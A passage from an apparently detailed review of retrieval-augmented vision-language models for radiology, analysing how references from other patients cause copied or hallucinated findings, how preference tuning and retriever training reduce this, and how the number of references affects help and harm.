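|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical F1 | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |
| Reports with any unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Reports with a retrieval-induced hallucination | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| Reports with a copied eight-word span | 0% | 95% | 100% |

Clinical F1 compares the findings in the generated reports with those in the radiologists' reports. Relevant references doubled the score, and mismatched ones cut it to about a fifth of its original value. In an earlier pilot with 20 studies, relevant references also roughly doubled the score.

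The original report for one test X-ray listed no abnormality. LLaVA-1.5 also reported none when given only the image. When it was also given relevant references, it reported a lung lesion that appeared only in the retrieved reports, and with mismatched references it reported six unsupported findings.

Without references, the rate of retrieval-induced hallucination is 0% by definition, because there is no retrieved report to supply a finding. The rise to 76% therefore needs a control for coincidence, since a model might wrongly report an effusion by itself when one of the references also happens to mention one. To estimate how often this happens, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports written without references with the references those patients would have received. In 18% of these reports, an unsupported finding also appeared in the unseen references. The observed rates of 76% and 98%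 are four to five times as high.

The 18% rate of coincidental matches in this control is a fair baseline for LLaVA-1.5, but other models need their own because the rate depends on how many false findings a model produces without references. Only 32 of the 100 reports that LLaVA-1.5 wrote from the image alone had any false findings, so the rate could not have exceeded 32%. In 18 of those 32 reports, more than half, a false finding matched the unseen references. A model that invented findings in 80% of its reports without references might therefore match them by coincidence in about 45% of its reports.

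The same results also give a rough harmful rate, if a "right" report is one without unsupported findings. Without references, 68 reports were right by this standard, and mismatched references introduced unsupported findings into 67 of them. Idoko and colleagues do not give the corresponding count for relevant references, but the share of reports with unsupported findings rose from 32% to 80%, so at least 48 of the 68 must have gained unsupported findings.

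The 100 test studies behind these percentages come from only 27 patients, and the archive comes from 99. If the 100 studies were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the 76% figure would be 67% to 83%. If each patient's studies tended to give the same result, the effective sample size would be closer to 27, and the interval would be 57% to 88%. Even that wider interval is well above the coincidence rate, whose own interval would reach up to 36%. The result for normal X-rays is less certain, because those 28 studies could come from only a few healthy people.

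Copied text is the most direct evidence of how another patient's findings enter a report. Idoko and colleagues looked for runs of at least eight words that appeared in both the generated report and a reference, but not in the patient's own report. With relevant references, 95% of the generated reports contained such a run. The longest run in a typical report was 17 words, and one report had a run of 70. None of the reports written from the image alone contained such a run, so stock radiology phrases can't explain the result. LLaVA-1.5 copied descriptions of another patient's PICC line (a thin tube that runs from the arm to a vein near the heart), a goiter "as seen on prior CT" and a missing right breast.

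A copied sentence isn't necessarily false, since "heart size is normal" is true of many people. The 95% therefore measures copying, and the 76% is a better guide to harm. But the 76% still misses some harm, because it is based on CheXbert's labels, which don't include a goiter or an absent breast. CheXbert also makes mistakes, especially with lung lesions, the finding in the example above. The original report is an imperfect standard too, because a radiologist may leave out a minor finding.

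Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* that the mismatch between a retrieved report and the new image is "not merely a matter of retrieval quality". They give this as a reason for their own method, which uses no retrieval, but they do not measure it. The PICC line example partly supports them, because a reference could match the patient on every disease and still describe a tube she doesn't have. But retrieval quality clearly matters a great deal, since the same generator scores 0.402 with one set of references and 0.043 with another.

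A model can mention a tube the patient doesn't have even when it has no reference to copy from. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, asked two physicians to review reports on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. Their baseline model, which lacked the retrieval module, made unsupported statements about devices or procedures in 15 reports and unsupported comparisons with earlier scans in 20. Their full system, which included retrieval, made unsupported device or procedure statements in 7 reports and unsupported comparisons in 9. Models can learn such sentences from their training reports, so only a comparison with the retrieved text can show that a sentence was copied.

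### Why F1 and false findings can rise together

It seems odd that the references doubled the F1 score while putting false findings in three-quarters of the reports. The reason is that LLaVA-1.5 reported so little without them. Let T be the number of correct findings it reports, R the number of all findings it reports, and G the number of findings in the radiologists' reports. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2T}{R+G}$$

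Suppose ten patients have 20 findings between them. Without references, a model reports 4 findings, of which 3 are correct, and scores 6/24 = 0.25. With references, it reports 22, of which 10 are correct, and scores 20/42 = 0.48. The score almost doubles, but the number of false findings rises from 1 to 12.

The formula also shows how accurate an added finding has to be. One more reported finding adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if it is correct. On average, it raises the score whenever its chance of being correct is greater than F1/2. LLaVA-1.5 started at 0.201, so anything with more than about a 10% chance of being right would help its score. About 27% of the findings in the relevant references were right for the patient. LLaVA-1.5 could have copied them blindly and still improved. In the mismatched references none of the abnormalities applied, and the score collapsed.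 (The rule is exact only when the score pools all findings together. Other ways of averaging change the threshold somewhat.)

By the same rule, a model that started with an F1 of 0.60 would improve only if more than 30% of the added findings were right, and blind copying from the same references would lower its score. The doubling is therefore due as much to the weakness of LLaVA-1.5 as to the value of the references.

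In 55 of the 100 studies, LLaVA-1.5's report with relevant references included a true finding that the model had missed when given only the image. Yet the omission rate fell only from 0.80 to 0.74. Idoko and colleagues don't define that rate precisely, but the two results are consistent if it is the share of reports that miss at least one finding, because a report can gain one true finding and still lack another.

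F1 weights missed and invented findings equally, but they rarely do equal clinical harm. A normal X-ray has no abnormalities for a reference case to help identify, so copying abnormalities from the reference can only do harm. Idoko and colleagues point out that these errors lead to unnecessary scans and referrals for healthy people, and that this is most likely where no specialist is available to check the report.

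### Do other models do the same?

The closest comparison with a radiology-trained model comes from Fan and colleagues, who trained their system on MIMIC-CXR and tested it on 3,858 samples. Adding only their retrieval module raised recall (the share of true findings that the model reported) from 49.0% to 54.7% and F1 from 0.460 to 0.477, but it also raised the hallucination rate from 41.5% to 46.0%. These changes are in the same direction as those for LLaVA-1.5 but far smaller, probably because the model started out much stronger and had learned to use retrieved material during training.

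Retrieval itself may not have caused that rise in hallucinations. Fan and colleagues also tested a component that predicts diagnoses and passes them to the report writer. Adding only that component, without retrieval, raised hallucinations to 43.9%. Perhaps anything that makes a model report more findings also makes it report more false ones. The full system, which combined retrieval with both of their other components, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 39.1%, and still had higher recall than the baseline.

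Liang and colleagues provide a clearer counterexample in CT. Their model retrieves reference sentences only at certain points in a report, about 1.5 times per report on average, and was trained with both good and poor references. Recall rose from 46.9% to 52.0%, and precision, the share of reported findings that were correct, rose from 47.4% to 50.2%. If these averages behave like pooled counts, the model found about five more of every hundred true findings, with almost no change in the number of false ones. The gain depended on not using references too often. When the researchers instead inserted them at the shortest of three fixed intervals, F1 fell to 0.453, slightly below the 0.462 the same model scored without retrieval.

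Some models also report so many false findings without references that retrieval can add fewer. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays without references. On the normal X-rays, 54% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 89% from Google's Gemini 3 Flash contained errors. These rates are not comparable with the 32% for LLaVA-1.5 because the tasks included suggesting possible diagnoses, which invites speculation about a healthy patient. But they do show that a false finding on a normal X-ray may not come from a retrieved report.

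The best evidence on stronger models comes from Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, who tested ten models on 240 chest X-rays. Each model had to choose one of 12 labels, first from the image alone and then with extra material. The extra material included a preliminary note based on the patient's own report, the same kind of note rewritten to suggest a wrong diagnosis, and an X-ray of another patient who had the wrong diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for the three commercial models and the two trained on medical images:

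| Model | Image only | Accurate note | Misleading note | Another patient's X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 70.8 | 10.8 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2 | 66.2 | 11.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3 | 68.8 | 10.4 | 22.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 31.7 | 64.6 | 12.1 | 16.2 |
| NV-Reason-CXR | 35.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 | 27.1 |

The first three columns resemble the F1 scores of LLaVA-1.5, with a large gain from accurate text and a collapse with misleading text. Greater general ability did not protect the commercial models from the misleading notes, and the small radiology model NV-Reason-CXR held up best against them.

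Another patient's X-ray harmed answers less than a misleading note did. When misleading text turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer was the suggested diagnosis 75% of the time. For misleading images, which included arrows pointing to the wrong place as well as other patients' X-rays, the figure was 18%. A random choice among the 11 wrong labels would match the suggestion 9% of the time, so many of the changes with images may reflect the instability that appears whenever the prompt changes. This suggests that another patient's diagnosis enters mainly through the report's text.

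Lee and colleagues wrote their misleading notes to be plausible and to contradict the image, so their results are closer to Idoko and colleagues' mismatched condition than to ordinary retrieval. Templates like that of Chu and colleagues also label a retrieved report as another patient's, whereas Lee and colleagues presented their notes as describing the current patient. A strong model might discount another patient's report more readily, but these experiments did not test that.

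## Why models follow references over the image, and training against it

The copied sentences that Idoko and colleagues found show where a model's words came from, but not whether the model first checked those words against the image. One way to test this is to remove the image and see whether the answer stays the same.

### Taking the image away

In *MMed-RAG*, Xia and colleagues tested whether LLaVA-Med-1.5 copies its answers from references, using yes/no questions about eye images from Harvard-FairVLMed. They replaced each patient's image with the least similar one their retriever could find, then added random noise until almost nothing of it was left. Of the questions the model answered wrongly with only this noisy image, it answered 55.08% correctly once they added the references retrieved for the patient's original image. They call this share the copy-reference rate. Because the noisy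 image gave the model no information about the patient, they conclude that the model took these answers directly from the references.

The 55% figure could overstate copying. Adding any text to a prompt changes some answers, and changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question makes it right. A second run with references for an unrelated patient would have shown how many answers change this way. The figure could also understate copying, because the test doesn't count cases where the model copies references that support its wrong answer.

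Following the references is also fairly sensible when the image is pure noise, since they are the only evidence left, although the best response would be to ask for a usable image. A more informative test would swap in a clear image of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, so that the image and the references disagree. Lee and colleagues created this kind of conflict by writing misleading notes for chest X-rays, and most of the models they tested followed the notes.

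Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on three other models:

| | LLaVA-Med-1.5 | Med-Flamingo | miniGPT-Med | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-reference rate | 55.08% | 60.17% | 56.75% | 12.54% |
| Over-reliance ratio | 43.31% | 33.74% | 46.06% | 24.80% |

The paper's appendix defines the second row as shares of all errors, which settles the doubt about the 43.31%. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, copied far less than the three medical models. Xia and colleagues suggest that it had better visual training and perhaps some preference tuning. It would also get a low copy-reference rate if it declined to answer questions about noise. That would be good behaviour, but it would reveal little about how the model treats a clear image. Even so, a quarter of its errors were on questions that it could answer correctly without references.

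*TemMed-Bench* includes a test with no patient image at all. Its 2,000 yes/no questions ask how a finding changed between two chest X-rays of the same patient. The reference is another pair of X-rays, usually from someone else, with a report on what changed. Two models answered from the patient's images, from the reference, and from both:

| Model | Patient's images only | Reference only | Both |
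|---|---|---|---|
| HealthGPT | 46.30% | 68.40% | 69.90% |
| GPT-4o | 51.65% | 69.55% | 64.85% |

Adding the patient's images to the reference raised the score of HealthGPT, a medical model with 14 billion parameters, by only 1.5 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 4.7. The researchers attribute the drop to GPT-4o setting aside the reference on some questions and relying on its own reading of the images, which was close to guessing. The prompt for the combined test may also have contributed. It told the models to use the reference only for comparison, not directly for diagnosis, and GPT-4o may have followed that instruction more closely than HealthGPT did.

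It is unclear how much of the 68% or 69% depended on finding a *similar* patient. Words like "stable" and "unchanged" are very common in reports on change, so a randomly chosen report might also give the correct answer to many of these questions. A control using random reports would be easy to run.

Some models do depend on the image. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.15% on the same questions without references, but 54.15% when the researchers replaced the current X-ray with a random one. A retrieved report raised its score only to 81.80%. A model that reads images well seems to have less to gain from references than one that can barely read images, for which following the reference is the better strategy.

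### A model that starts saying yes

The results of Chu and colleagues seem at first to show another model following its references. They asked RadFM, a medical model trained on prompts with several images, 9,411 yes/no questions about diseases in MIMIC-CXR X-rays. When RadFM was also given five reference cases with their images and reports, its recall rose from 0.206 to 0.920 and its precision fell from 0.921 to 0.770. For every 100 findings actually present, RadFM answered yes about 22 times across all the questions without references, and about 2 of those answers were wrong. With references, it answered yes about 120 times, and about 28 of those answers were wrong.

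The published F1 scores allow a fuller estimate, although they do not follow from the precision and recall in the usual way. They fit a weighted average of two F1 scores, one for yes answers and one for no answers, if about 71% of the questions have the answer yes. This reproduces the scores of all five methods in the comparison to within 0.003, so it is probably what Chu and colleagues calculated. The other rates follow from it, though they are reconstructions and not published results:

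| | No references | Five references |
|---|---|---|
| Present findings answered yes | 21% | 92% |
| Absent findings answered yes | 4% | 68% |
| All questions answered correctly | 42% | 75% |

By this estimate, the helpful rate was at least 51% and the harmful rate at least 18%. The 75% score is only four points above what a program would have scored by always answering yes. Yes was usually the right answer because Chu and colleagues asked about diseases named in the reports, and most of those diseases were present. A real patient doesn't have most of the diseases one could ask about. If the rates stayed the same, references would lower RadFM's accuracy on any question set where yes is the right answer to fewer than about 47% of the questions.

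Another result from the same study suggests that the reports don't explain all these extra yeses. When the prompt contained the similar patients' images without their reports, the F1 score rose from 0.381 to 0.705. Reports alone gave 0.711, and both together gave 0.721. The images alone, which contain no sentences to copy, thus produced about 95% of the rise seen with both. They may have given RadFM information about the likely diseases, or a prompt with several images may have made it more likely to say yes. Either way, the jump in recall is weaker evidence of copying than the image-swap test.

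### Irrelevant examples and the last example

Irrelevant references can also affect a model's answer. For *SMMILE* (Rieff, Varma and colleagues, 2025), 11 medical experts wrote 111 problems, each with a question about an image and at least two worked examples meant to help a model answer it. Adding one irrelevant example to each problem lowered the average score of nine open models from 24.9% to 22.7% when the example was random, and to 22.6% when it came from the same medical specialty.

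The drop for same-specialty examples is 9.5% of the original score. The paper's abstract presents this as the largest drop an irrelevant example can cause, but it is an average. LLaVA-Med fell from 10.2% to 1.9%, while one of the Qwen models improved by more than two points. With only 111 problems, each score has a standard error of about four points, so most of the changes for single models could be chance. An example from the right specialty was no safer than a random one, which is the result that matters for retrieval.

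The order of the examples had a much larger effect. Rieff and colleagues took 69 problems in which at least one example had the same answer as the question, and controlled where that example appeared. Accuracy was up to 71 points higher when a matching example came last than when the matching examples came earlier, and up to 47 points lower when one came first than when they came later. A model that just repeated the last answer it saw would produce this pattern.

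This could matter for prompts like Chu and colleagues', where the question comes last. If the references run from most to least similar, the weakest match is in the most influential position. Reversing the order would be easy and seems worth testing. But the effect may be smaller for radiology reports, because a report rarely contains a ready-made answer to the question.

### Teaching with pairs of answers

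In 2024, Xia and colleagues tried to correct these habits by training the model further, first in *RULE* and then in *MMed-RAG*. Both systems use preference tuning, which shows a model two answers to a question and makes one of them more likely and the other less likely. The specific method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen copy of the original, π_o. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the training minimizes

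$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_o(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_o(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β controls how closely the model must stay to the original.

Suppose a misleading reference describes an enlarged heart, but the patient's heart is normal. Asked whether the heart is enlarged, the original model gives the right answer, "no", a probability of 40% and "yes" 60%. Training changes these probabilities to 70% and 30%. The ratio of new to original probability is then 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for "no" and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for "yes". The odds of the right answer have therefore risen by a factor of 1.75/0.5 = 3.5, and with β = 1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.25. The formula doesn't include the reason "no" was the better answer. Depending on the choice of training pairs, the model could learn to use the heart's appearance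 more, to rely less on references, or to answer "no" more often.

For *RULE*, Xia and colleagues built preference pairs only from questions that the model answered correctly by itself but incorrectly with references. In each pair, the correct answer is preferred and the incorrect one is rejected. Because the references are misleading in every pair, a model could do well in training by learning to ignore all references, but it would then lose the corrections that references provide.

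*MMed-RAG* adds two other kinds of pair. The names in this table are only labels, and the counts are for its radiology questions:

| Pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pair | Right answer from the patient's image and the references | The same right answer from a noise image and the references | 1,612 |
| Helped pair | Right answer with references | Wrong answer without references | 1,989 |
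| Harmed pair | Right answer without references | Wrong answer with references | 1,235 |

The image pairs are unusual because both answers in a pair are identical and correct. Training makes that answer more likely when the model receives the patient's image and less likely when it receives noise instead, so the model can meet both goals only by using the image.

Xia and colleagues support this with some theory, and its simplest case is easy to follow. Let the answer be proportional to some measurement in the image, with coefficient θ. If that coefficient is a in the preferred answers and b in the rejected ones, then full training by DPO gives

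$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\frac{a-b}{\beta}$$

A noise image has no relation to the answer, so b is near zero and the model comes to rely more on the image. But the step is the same size whatever the starting point, so a model that already gave the image the right weight would overshoot. Xia and colleagues' general theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the original model gives the image little weight. That may well be true of LLaVA-Med-1.5, but is less likely for a newer model with better vision.

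### What the training achieved

The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-Med-1.5 in *RULE*. For comparison, the last row shows the untrained model with beam search, which builds several possible answers word by word and keeps the most probable.

| | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references | 75.47% | 63.03% | 75.79% |
| Plain retrieval | 77.15% | 66.21% | 67.35% |
| Preference tuning and plain retrieval | 84.07% | 84.81% | 80.14% |
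| No references, beam search | 76.91% | 80.93% | 81.56% |

A fairly small amount of tuning added 6.9, 18.6 and 12.8 points over plain retrieval, and references no longer lowered accuracy on MIMIC-CXR.

The beam-search row makes these results harder to interpret. On the eye images, beam search, which only changes how the model chooses words, achieves most of the apparent gain over the original 63% without references or training. On MIMIC-CXR, the untrained model with beam search did slightly better than the tuned model with plain retrieval, though calibrating k as well raised the tuned model to 83.92%. The comparison doesn't include the tuned model without references. Some of the gain may have nothing to do with retrieval, because preference tuning also teaches a model what right answers on these collections tend to look like.

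The training data had to resemble the task. When Xia and colleagues built the pairs from image descriptions instead of yes/no questions, accuracy on the eye images fell from 84.81% to 67.49%. They suspect that the description pairs only pushed answers away from the references without teaching the model to weigh them. Mixing both formats raised accuracy on the eye images only to 67.96%, and on IU-Xray the mix scored 76.33%, lower than plain retrieval. In their attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of the prompt, the tuned model gave less weight to the references, but the maps come from a single case.

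Xia and colleagues found that the over-reliance ratio fell from 43.31% to 8.38% after *MMed-RAG* training, and the copy-reference rate fell from 55.08% to 28.19%. The first result is more convincing, because the copy-reference rate was measured with the same kind of noise images as the image pairs used in training. The model may have learned to answer differently when it sees noise without getting better at reading clear images.

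The gains in report writing are even more doubtful. *TemMed-Bench* compares *MMed-RAG*'s reports with those from a trivial method that copies the most similar patient's report word for word. On the average of three scores for shared wording, the copied reports got 30.03 on IU-Xray and 23.81 on MIMIC-CXR, while *MMed-RAG*'s got 29.80 and 18.69. Copying another patient's report is enough to match these scores, so they can't show that a model has learned to use the image.

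In 2025, Chu and colleagues tried exercises closer to the skill. They gave a model several X-rays and one report and asked which image the report belonged to, told it to describe only the third image, or had it answer questions with retrieved cases in the prompt. They trained LLaVA, a general model that normally takes one image at a time, on 10,000 examples of each exercise. With three references, it found 94.4% of the true findings, compared with 47.5% for a version trained on single X-rays and tested without references. Its precision was slightly lower, at 89.7% compared with 95.3%.

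That is about 11 false findings for every 100 true ones, compared with about 28 for RadFM with references and no extra training. Training the model to match reports to images seems to have helped, since training on retrieved cases alone gave a recall of only 86.7%. But precision was slightly higher without the matching task, at 91.4%, so part of the difference in recall again comes from the model answering yes more often.

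### Does resistance cost help?

A model that ignores bad references may ignore good ones too. To see why, suppose a model adds up its evidence for the right answer, with i for the image, r for the reference and w for how much it trusts references. It answers correctly when

$$i+w\,r>0$$

One patient has a clear image and a misleading reference (i = 1, r = −2), while another has a misleading image and a good reference (i = −1, r = 2). The model answers correctly for the first patient only if w is below 0.5 and for the second only if w is above 0.5, so no fixed level of trust in the reference works for both. Training can solve this only by improving how the model reads images or by making its trust depend on the particular reference.

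Without such training, the trade-off does appear in practice. GPT-4o lost nearly five points on *TemMed-Bench* because it discounted the references. In the chest X-ray experiment by Lee and colleagues, NV-Reason-CXR resisted misleading notes best but also gained the least from accurate ones. When Ding and colleagues shortened their assistant's notes, both helpful and harmful flips decreased.

Xia and colleagues report that tuning in *RULE* cut the error rate by 42.9% and the over-reliance ratio by 47.3% on average. The harmful rate is the product of the two, so by a rough calculation it fell by about 70%. If the average cut in the ratio applies to each collection, the harmful rate fell from 10.8% to about 4% on IU-Xray and from 19.2% to about 6% on MIMIC-CXR. On the same assumption, the helpful rate barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.6% on IU-Xray and from 10.7% to 10.5% on MIMIC-CXR.

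These figures suggest that training the model to resist references barely reduced how much they help, but they compare the tuned model with references to the untuned model without them. Any answers that the training itself corrected are therefore counted as help from the references. If there were many of those, the references' own contribution has shrunk, and the published results can't rule that out.

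*MMed-RAG* offers a second check, because Xia and colleagues trained the model on each kind of pair separately and in combination. The scores average accuracy, F1 and AUROC. The first row, for the same retrieval with no preference tuning, comes from another of the paper's tables:

| Pairs used in training | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.56 | 75.74 |
| Image | 80.19 | 79.42 |
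| Helped | 80.27 | 79.35 |
| Harmed | 81.30 | 80.07 |
| Image and helped | 82.58 | 82.08 |
| Image and harmed | 82.96 | 82.87 |
| Helped and harmed | 83.61 | 83.89 |
| All three | 85.58 | 87.02 |

Helped and harmed pairs are the best combination of two kinds of pairs on both collections. (Xia and colleagues write that image and harmed pairs were the best, but this doesn't match their own numbers.) There is therefore no sign that learning to resist bad references interferes with learning to use good ones. Part of the improvement probably comes from the extra training data that combining pairs provides, but the result is still a good argument for including helped pairs, which *RULE* left out.

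So the harm seems avoidable if a model is trained on both good and poor references. Liang and colleagues trained a CT model this way, and it found more true findings with almost no increase in false ones. A proper test would be to give the tuned model only good references, then only bad ones, then none, and report B(k) and H(k) each time.

### Training the retriever instead

Another way around the trade-off is to keep bad references out of the prompt. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that a better retriever can help slightly more than preference tuning. On IU-Xray, replacing a fine-tuned BiomedCLIP with *MMed-RAG*'s own retriever raised accuracy from 79.09% to 84.82%, and preference tuning then raised it to 89.54%.

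That retriever still learned only to match images with their own reports, without any information about how the references affected the model's answers. Mazor and Hope (2026) supplied that information in CLARE, a system described in *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*. They first trained the model to answer questions with one reference case in the prompt, then froze the model and trained the retriever.

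For each training question, CLARE tries the retrieved cases one at a time and records the probability that the model answers correctly with each. If three cases give probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, dividing by their sum gives target weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. CLARE also converts the retriever's similarity scores into weights and trains the retriever to bring them closer to the targets. The first case should then rank higher for similar questions.

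CLARE also combines references in an unusual way, putting each one in a separate prompt and taking a weighted average of the results as the final answer. In the example, equal weights would give the right answer a probability of 0.5, and the target weights would give it 0.66. Because the references never share a prompt, none can have more influence because it appears last.

The training favors references that lead to the right answer, even if they aren't especially relevant. In one of Mazor and Hope's examples, a breast ultrasound showed no sign of cancer. The ordinary retriever chose a case with a suspicious lesion, and the model answered that there was cancer. The trained retriever chose a hardly informative but harmless case about shrinking lymph nodes, and the model answered correctly. A clinician who reads the references to check the answer may find such choices puzzling. The retriever's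 choices also depend on the model used to train it, so a hospital that changed its model might have to retrain the retriever.

The table shows average accuracy for two general-purpose models with no medical pre-training. The classification column covers five sets of images, only one of them chest X-rays, and the closed questions come from three other collections:

| | Qwen2-VL (7B), classification | Qwen2-VL (7B), closed questions | Pixtral (12B), classification | Pixtral (12B), closed questions |
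|---|---|---|---|---|
| No references | 59% | 81% | 61% | 81% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 64% | 85% | 64% | 83% |
| CLARE | 67% | 87% | 67% | 85% |
| Oracle choice of reference | 71% | 91% | 73% | 92% |

Training the retriever gave a small but consistent gain of two or three points over ordinary retrieval. In the same comparison, *MMed-RAG* with a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model averaged 64% on classification and 84% on closed questions, and Qwen2-VL with ordinary retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning did about as well. The 2024 methods showed that training could reduce over-reliance on references, but a newer model with simpler training has since reached similar accuracy.

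Mazor and Hope also found that different references often lead the model to different answers for the same patient. They call these cases inconsistent retrieval predictions. CLARE's improvement over ordinary retrieval was clearest in these cases. Models that used no references also did worse on them, which suggests that references have the most influence when the image is difficult to read.

The oracle row shows the results if someone who knew the right answer picked the reference. The gap is wide for the chest X-rays, where Pixtral scores 56% with CLARE and 67% with the oracle. Mazor and Hope conclude that useful references often reach the model but get lost among less helpful ones. They asked OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to pick the best reference, and it did no better than CLARE.

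The gap between CLARE and the oracle probably exaggerates how much choosing better references could help. If two references lead to different answers to a yes/no question, one of the answers must be right, so the oracle always succeeds. A model that answered at random with each of five references would have an oracle score of 97%, even though none of the references were useful. For yes/no questions, the gap is the share of questions on which the references led to different answers and CLARE was wrong. On the closed questions, that share is about 4% for Qwen2-VL and 7% for Pixtral. For some of those questions, a reference really explained the image, while for others the right answer came from chance.

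## What happens as the number of references grows

Someone still has to decide how many references (k) to put in the prompt, whatever the model has learned about using them. Each additional reference may correct the answer or make it wrong. A simple probability model shows how both chances grow with k, and measured results show where its predictions are wrong.

### Two chances that grow together

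Suppose that, for a given question, each reference has a 30% chance of being helpful (pointing to the right answer) and a 15% chance of being misleading (pointing to a wrong one). The remaining 55% of references have no bearing on the question. If the references are independent, the chance that k of them include at least one helpful case is 1 − 0.7^k, and the chance that they include at least one misleading case is 1 − 0.85^k:

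| References (k) | At least one helpful | At least one misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 66% | 39% |
| 5 | 83% | 56% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% |

The chance of help starts higher than the chance of a misleading case but levels off sooner, because another helpful case adds nothing to it once the prompt has one. The fourth reference raises the chance of help by 10.3 points and the chance of a misleading case by 9.2. The fifth raises them by 7.2 and 7.8, and every later reference also adds more to the chance of a misleading case than to the chance of help. With a better retriever, this shift happens later. If only 5% of references were misleading, it would come at the seventh reference.

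These chances are not yet B(k) and H(k), because a helpful reference can only correct a wrong answer and a misleading one can only spoil a right answer. In the extreme case where one such reference is always enough, a model with accuracy A without references would have

$$B(k)=(1-A)(1-0.7^k),\qquad H(k)=A\,(1-0.85^k)$$

References then raise accuracy only if A is below 67% at k = 1, 63% at k = 3, 60% at k = 5 and 55% at k = 10. A model that starts at 65% would become more accurate with one reference but less accurate with three. LLaVA-Med-1.5, which started at 75% on IU-Xray, would become less accurate at all four values of k. In fact, plain retrieval raised its accuracy slightly, so either its references were better than the ones used in this calculation or a single misleading reference often failed to change its answer.

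### What the simple model leaves out

The most important omission is what a model does when its references disagree. In the example, 21% of prompts with three references contain both a helpful and a misleading case, and 78% of prompts with ten do. Suppose a model goes with whichever side has more references:

| References (k) | More helpful than misleading | More misleading than helpful |
|---|---|---|
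| 1 | 30% | 15% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% |
| 5 | 57% | 19% |
| 10 | 69% | 17% |

The risk that references harm this model's answers barely changes after the third reference, while the chance that they help keeps rising. Ten references would be a poor choice for a model that any single misleading case can sway, even with the same retriever and the same references. Retrieval quality alone therefore cannot determine the best number of references.

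Following the majority works here only because helpful references are twice as common as misleading ones. For some patients, misleading references are more common. In the test set of Idoko and colleagues, 72% of the chest X-rays were abnormal. If a retriever drew at random from an archive with the same proportion, the majority of a healthy patient's references would be abnormal 72% of the time at k = 1, 81% at k = 3 and 86% at k = 5. Retrieving more references could therefore help the average patient but harm healthy ones.

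The simple model also uses the same odds for every reference, although a retriever puts its best matches first. If the chance of help started at 30% and fell by three percentage points with each rank, the fourth reference would already add more risk than help.

A near-duplicate reference adds little help or harm, because two studies of the same earlier patient may have almost the same report. Ten references made up of five identical pairs would be worth only five. Still, the assumption of independence held fairly well in the small archive of Idoko and colleagues. The closest match was abnormal for 15 of their 28 normal X-rays. If three references were drawn independently at that rate, about 25 of the 28 X-rays would have at least one abnormal case among them, and 24 did.

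Adding a reference can also change the position of the others relative to the question, and in *SMMILE* the position of one matching example changed accuracy by tens of points. It also makes the prompt longer, which can push useful text past the model's input limit. A reference has no effect unless the model uses it.

### More worked examples for medical images

The clearest peak appears in *MedICL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a system that gives a model filtered examples, each with an image, a question and the right answer. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Med with no further training. It answered open questions from VQA-RAD, a collection of radiology images with questions from clinicians. The score, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, was 39.10% with two examples, 43.60% with six and 43.05% with eight.

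Park and colleagues attribute the fall after six examples to less relevant examples diluting the prompt. That is plausible, but the fall is only 0.55 points. Mazor and Hope count 453 questions in the whole VQA-RAD test set, including the yes/no ones, so the fall amounts to at most two or three answers. The rise from two to six examples could amount to as many as 20, so it is easier to believe. The number of examples is also not quite equivalent to k in an ordinary prompt, because MedICL answers each question with three different sets of examples and combines the results.

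The choice of examples affected the score more than their number did. When Park and colleagues replaced the selected examples with random ones, the score fell by 12.4 points, nearly three times the gain from using six examples instead of two. Removing the system's rule for ordering the examples lowered the score by 6.55 points, also more than that gain.

They also gave 10% of the stored examples wrong labels, which lowered the score of plain similarity search from 33.75% to 28.10%, slightly below the 29.67% for LLaVA-Med with no examples. If plain search also used six examples, about 47% of its prompts contained at least one wrong label, compared with 19% if it had used two. As the simple model predicts, a small share of bad cases in an archive can appear in the prompts for a large share of patients as k grows.

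A year earlier, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented in-context learning for multimodal large language models in disease classification*, had reported more encouraging results for a method called RAICL. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, a general model with 7 billion parameters, to choose a diagnosis for IU chest X-rays and for microscope slides of five types of tumor. The prompt imitated a conversation in which the model had already classified 1, 5 or 10 similar cases correctly. The table shows accuracy with one of their image encoders (ResNet-18) and one of their text encoders (BERT):

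| Cases and search method | No examples | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, by image | 79.2% | 86.6% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Chest X-rays, by text | 79.2% | 85.9% | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| Tumor slides, by image | 78.5% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 77.7% |
| Tumor slides, by text | 78.5% | 81.9% | 85.7% | 87.0% |

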